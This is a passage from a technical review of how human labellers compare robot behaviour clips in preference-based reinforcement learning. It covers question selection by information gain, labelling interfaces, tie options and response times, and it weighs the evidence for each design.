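A labeller who understands the question still has to guess if the two clips look the same. Learning algorithms can make this more common by selecting the pairs expected to be most informative, which are often hard for people to judge. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), researchers trained simulated robots on real people's choices. They found that the two clips often looked identical to people in the pairs where the reward models' predictions differed most, so they let people skip difficult pairs and drew more of the pairs at random.

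*DAPPER* (2025) measured how the similarity of two clips affects how hard they are to tell apart. The study set a target for the robot's behaviour, so every pair had a correct answer. People called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but could tell every pair apart once the difference was large enough. When they chose one clip over the other, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity.

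The algorithm would learn too little if people compared only very different clips, even though those comparisons are easy. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a robot learning to walk, whose early clips mostly show it falling over. If labellers only say that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forwards against lying still. Consistent with this, Metcalf and colleagues found that training on the pairs people agreed on most worked no better than training on random pairs.

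### Counting the labeller's own uncertainty

In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) choose questions using a formula that balances how much the robot would learn against how hard the question would be for the labeller. Their robot keeps many candidate reward functions and updates the probability of each after every answer.

An earlier method, volume removal, selects pairs for which the robot considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same clip twice is an optimal question by this standard, although the answer gives no information. In another of their examples, a car has to learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. Splitting the range in half means asking whether the labeller prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, a difference too small for anyone to judge.

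Their alternative is to maximise the information gain:

$$\text{information gain} = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[H(q \mid w)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the answer, $w$ is a candidate reward function, and $H$ is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 when the result is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how unsure the labeller would be, averaged over the candidates.

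Suppose the robot has two equally likely candidates, a labeller who likes to merge fast and one who likes to merge slowly. For either of them, let the gap in reward be 0.1 between 24.9 and 25.1 mph, and 5 between 20 and 30 mph:

| | 24.9 or 25.1 mph | 20 or 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller who likes speed picks the faster clip | 52.5% | 99.3% |
| Labeller who dislikes speed picks the faster clip | 47.5% | 0.7% |
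| Robot's uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Labeller's uncertainty | 0.998 bits | 0.058 bits |
| Information gain | 0.002 bits | 0.942 bits |

The two questions score equally on volume removal because the robot can't predict the answer to either, but the second scores about 500 times as high as the first on information gain.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods with people. Fifteen judged simulated driving and a simulated robot tossing an object, and 12 judged a real robot arm. In each task they answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also reported fewer information-gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour learned from their information-gain answers (p < 0.05).

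However, volume removal is a weak baseline, since its ideal question asks people to compare two identical clips. The study doesn't show how much better information gain is than choosing pairs at random. Bıyık and colleagues also counted wrong answers only for synthetic labellers, because they had no known reward against which to check the real participants' answers.

The formula also relies on the preference model to predict what people will find hard. That worked here because the reward was a weighted sum of a few visible features, so clips that looked alike had similar rewards. If two drone flights differ only in energy use, and the model gives energy a large weight, the formula will rate the question as easy even though the labeller can't see any difference. A similar problem may explain the identical-looking pairs in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, because neural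 networks' predictions can differ widely over details that people don't notice.

Answering a question can also take the labeller time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for this from the information gain, and the robot stops asking when the penalty exceeds the gain for every remaining question. They tried making the penalty smaller for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which should be easier to interpret, but only with synthetic labellers. In another of their studies, participants had to wait about 45 seconds for the program to generate each question, and several complained.

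### Changing the scene

Some comparisons are uninformative because of where the behaviour takes place. If the only short route across a map runs over grass, a labeller who picks it may want a short trip or may like grass, and more pairs on the same map won't show which.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot change the map, for example by turning the grass into gravel. For each imagined scene, the program draws several reward functions from its current candidates, plans the best route for each, and shows the labeller the pair of routes with the highest information gain. In experiments that included a user study, this produced more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and participants reported a lower mental workload.

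This approach addresses representation mismatch caused by two features always varying together in the clips, but it can separate only features the designer has listed. If the reward model doesn't include colour, for example, changing the scene won't reveal that a labeller cares about it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* focuses questions on features that a person's earlier demonstrations neglected. The robot first keeps its estimates for the features the person demonstrated well, discards those for the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have almost no weight. The pairs with the highest information gain are then those that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In the study with people, it significantly improved the learned reward, and telling people which feature to watch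 increased the benefit.

### Helping labellers notice more

A well-chosen pair doesn't help if the labeller misses the difference. *FARPLS* began with a study in which 12 people compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. Afterwards, each person watched a recording of their screen and explained what they had been thinking.

The participants had three main difficulties. They didn't know at first what to judge by, because they didn't know what the robot could do. One thought that knocking over the can was serious until he saw the robot push a can down and grab it anyway. They also overlooked details, such as a slight collision between the can and the table. Finally, they got tired, and one called the session "incredibly tedious", although it took only 15 minutes on average.

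The labelling tool that the researchers then built addresses each of these problems:

- **Order:** labellers first see pairs from different groups of similar behaviours, which gives them an idea of the range. Later pairs take account of similarity, familiarity and disagreement between labellers.
- **Key moments:** buttons replay events such as collisions, the pick-up, the release and the can's highest point. Where both videos contain the event, the two replays loop side by side.
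- **Unusual features:** a chart shows the feature on which each video is furthest from the average, such as contact force or power use.
- **Feedback:** the tool regularly repeats an earlier pair. It praises labellers who give the same answer and suggests a break to those who don't.

In the evaluation mentioned earlier, half of the 42 people used this tool and half used an ordinary display with two videos and a progress bar:

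| | Ordinary display | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Ease of establishing criteria (out of 7) | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Boredom (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Mental effort (out of 7) | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own answers (out of 7) | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The first four differences are statistically significant. The last two aren't, so labellers with the ordinary display were less consistent but felt about as confident as the others, and about as unsure whether they had overlooked something. In interviews, 18 of the 21 people with the ordinary display said they hadn't noticed power use, 14 hadn't noticed contact force and 8 hadn't noticed the gripper's angle to the can, but nobody had missed the collisions altogether.

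The study doesn't show which part of the tool helped, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. The feedback is a particular concern because it comes right after the repeated pairs, so people may have realised that the tool was checking their consistency and tried harder to remember their answers. The program also chose the two groups' pairs differently, so the repeated pairs may not have been equally hard for both groups.

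If we ignore ties and assume that people slip equally often on every pair, the consistency figures imply a slip rate of about 12% with the ordinary display and 6% with FARPLS. On close pairs, the lower rate makes each answer worth roughly a third more to an algorithm, but each answer took 39% longer. If random slips are the only concern, collecting more answers with the ordinary display might work just as well.

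FARPLS has a clearer advantage for features that people can't see. Labellers who don't know how hard the gripper squeezed the can will misjudge the pair however often they are asked, and displaying the force directly reduces this perception mismatch. One participant said he would use features such as power use to choose between videos that were equal on what mattered most to him. But charting the most unusual feature may lead people to judge by it even when it isn't important. The researchers did not train a reward model on the answers, so the study can't show whether the aids improve what an algorithm learns.

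### Camera angle and clip length

All 12 people in the first *FARPLS* study preferred the camera at the front, but no single view shows everything. The tool therefore uses the front view for the can's highest point, a view from above for its distance from the table edges, and a third view for collisions. A view people prefer can still mislead them, just as people were misled when the simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp the object. To test directly whether the view affects choices, researchers could show people the same pairs from two angles and count how many choices change.

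Longer clips show more of the consequences but take longer to judge. People took about 12 seconds per pair for the can videos, which lasted up to eight seconds, but only three to five seconds per pair for Christiano and colleagues' one- to two-second clips. Longer clips also require people to remember more, so Dennler and colleagues showed only three behaviours at a time. They added a box for keeping earlier behaviours because people in a pilot study wanted to refer back to them.

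### Comparing groups

Kompatscher and colleagues let people judge several clips at once. Labellers see a circular chart of all the current clips, with similar movements next to each other. Clicking a branch selects a group of clips. A second panel plays two groups side by side, and the labeller can remove clips that don't fit before choosing the better group. Grey lines on the chart suggest comparisons on which the reward models disagree, and coloured lines show comparisons already made.

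The program turns each answer into ordinary pairs. If a labeller prefers a group of five clips to a group of three, the program creates five pairs that together include every clip at least once. When the researchers used all 15 possible pairs instead, the trained policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning tried this interface and the ordinary one, with 21 minutes of labelling on each. They were training a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, with height as the tiebreaker:

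| | Ordinary pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected | – | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |

The group interface led to the better policy in seven of ten cases, but with so few people the difference in returns isn't statistically significant. Participants found it more efficient and felt more in control, but they also found it harder to use and more mentally demanding.

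The first two rows probably make the method look better than it is. Five pairs from a single judgement contain less information than five separate judgements, so the 86.7% increase in preferences overstates the increase in information. The slightly lower error rate could also come from easier questions, because people choose groups that clearly differ.

The paper's main result is a 69% improvement in returns over ordinary pairs, averaged across six simulated tasks. The labeller was a program that used the true returns to select groups ranging evenly from worst to best, whereas people would have to find such groups by watching the clips. When the program instead selected groups by the reward models' disagreement, the improvement was 41% and not statistically significant (p = 0.11). That version did worse than ordinary pairs when both used the same number of preferences (p = 0.04). Choosing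 a varied set of comparisons therefore seems to matter more than grouping the clips.

### "Same" and "can't tell"

Labellers who can decline to choose don't have to guess. In the *DAPPER* experiment, people called 60% of similar pairs indistinguishable. If they had guessed on those pairs and been right on 80% of the rest, their overall accuracy would have been only 62%.

Bıyık and colleagues extend the preference model to include the answer "about equal". A parameter $\delta$ sets how large a difference must be before the labeller is likely to notice it:

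$$P_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-(R_1-R_2)}},\qquad P_{\text{equal}}=\left(e^{2\delta}-1\right)P_1P_2$$

If $\delta$ is 1, the labeller calls two clips "about equal" 46% of the time when they are equally good and 10% of the time when their rewards differ by 3. Synthetic labellers that followed this model gave fewer wrong answers than those that always had to choose. Bıyık and colleagues didn't offer real people the "about equal" option when comparing question-selection methods.

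"Same" and "can't tell" should remain separate answers. "Same" means that the two clips are about equally good, which the algorithm can learn from, whereas "can't tell" may only mean that something blocked the view. If a labeller has to answer "same" when a robot's hand hides the object, the algorithm will learn that holding the object and missing it are equally good.

The evidence that these options improve the reward learned from real people is indirect. Metcalf and colleagues suspected that ties helped their crowd's early policies, but didn't test this. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* let people skip pairs, but its robots had also learned from earlier tasks, so the benefit of skipping is unclear. Cao and colleagues instead asked volunteers to avoid ties, and helped them decide by showing each clip's return, a number that doesn't exist outside an experiment.

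### Asking how much better

Bıyık suggests scaled comparisons, in which the labeller also indicates how strongly they prefer one behaviour, and has run user studies with them. In principle, a single answer can then provide information that would otherwise have to be inferred from the labeller's errors over many answers. But people may use the scale differently. If one person's "much better" is another's "slightly better", combining their answers creates a new choice-rule mismatch.

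*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the scale by showing the labeller two pairs of clips. The labeller first says which pair is easier to judge, then chooses the better clip in that pair and skips the harder pair. The algorithm assumes that the easier pair has the larger gap in reward.

This could resolve the earlier gamble between winning 11 and losing 10, where error-free choices couldn't show whether to gamble. One pair would show the win and the safe result, and the other would show the safe result and the loss. A labeller who finds the first pair easier to judge is indicating that the win is further from zero than the loss, so the agent should gamble. But with gaps of 11 and 10, the two pairs would feel almost equally easy.

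Feng and colleagues report faster learning on benchmarks in which robots move or handle objects, and expect the method to reduce mental effort. The method's main weakness is that a pair can be easy to compare for reasons unrelated to reward. A labeller may see much more easily that one robot is slightly faster than that another squeezed a cup too hard, even if the squeeze matters far more to them.

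Labellers can also explain a choice in words, such as "slower" or "further from the laptop". This addresses representation mismatch because the phrase names the feature that mattered. So far, there is better evidence that algorithms can use these explanations than that people can give useful ones. Participants in the study by Nayak and colleagues ticked their own reasons, but the large gains in Hwang and colleagues' tests came from reasons that a program wrote.

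### Timing the answer

People usually answer faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take may show how large the gap is without an extra question. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one option. If $v$ is the average rate at which evidence builds up and $a$ is the threshold, then

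$$P_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}},\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

If the threshold is 1 and the rate is half the gap in reward, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The second then gives these times, relative to a pair with no gap:

| Gap in reward | Chance of choosing the better clip | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

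As the gap grows from 3 to 6, choices hardly change but response time falls by almost half. Response times are therefore most useful when preferences are strong and people make too few errors to learn from. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reaches the same conclusion through theory and experiments, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the use of response times to other kinds of reward model, with a method designed to keep small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned reward.

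*ResponseRank* cites findings that response times often match the gaps that a model has learned from choices alone. The closest evidence for robot behaviour comes from *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026). Without telling participants, the researchers recorded how long they took to rate plans for handling objects. In one experiment, people tended to respond faster when the researchers' model predicted that evidence would build up faster (a correlation of −0.54). This is encouraging, because the participants were using a slider and had no reason to hurry. But the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation in response times, and the study was about explaining people's judgements, not training a robot.

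With video clips, response time also depends on when the important event happens. If the robot drops the cup in the last second, even someone with a very strong preference will answer late. In the evaluation of *FARPLS*, people also got faster as they labelled more pairs, so a quick answer near the end of a session doesn't necessarily mean a strong preference. An algorithm would have to correct for both effects before treating speed as a sign of strength of preference.

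### How strong is the evidence?

Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues point out in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that researchers often use synthetic feedback because studies with people are expensive and complicated. It therefore remains uncertain how much most of these designs improve a reward learned from real people. The table also includes question wording, training and similarity questions, which earlier sections cover.

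| Design | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with high information gain | Guessing on pairs that seem equally good | Moderate. People found the questions easier and preferred the resulting behaviour, but the comparison was with a weak method |
| Changing the scene | Representation mismatch from features that vary together | Moderate. More accurate rewards and lower workload, for listed features only |
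| Pairs aimed at neglected features | Missing information about those features | Moderate. Better learned rewards in a study with people |
| Key moments, feature charts and reminders | Perception mismatch and fatigue | Moderate for consistency (42 people), none for the learned reward |
| Comparing groups | Slow labelling and random errors | Weak. Ten experts gave more answers, but the gain in returns wasn't significant |
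| "Same" and "can't tell" | Forced guesses | Moderate for accuracy, weak for the learned reward |
| Scaled preferences | Unknown size of the gap | Some user studies, but people may use the scale differently |
| Choosing the easier of two pairs | Unknown size of the gap and forced guesses | Weak. Faster learning on benchmarks |
| Reasons in words | Representation mismatch | Weak for people. The largest gains used reasons from a program |
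| Response time | Unknown size of the gap | Weak for video clips. Times correlate with predicted difficulty |
| Question wording and training | Choice-rule mismatch | Mixed. Small groups, and better fit didn't always give better rewards |
| Similarity questions | Representation mismatch | Weak. Ten people's answers improved predictions of choices, with no test of policies |
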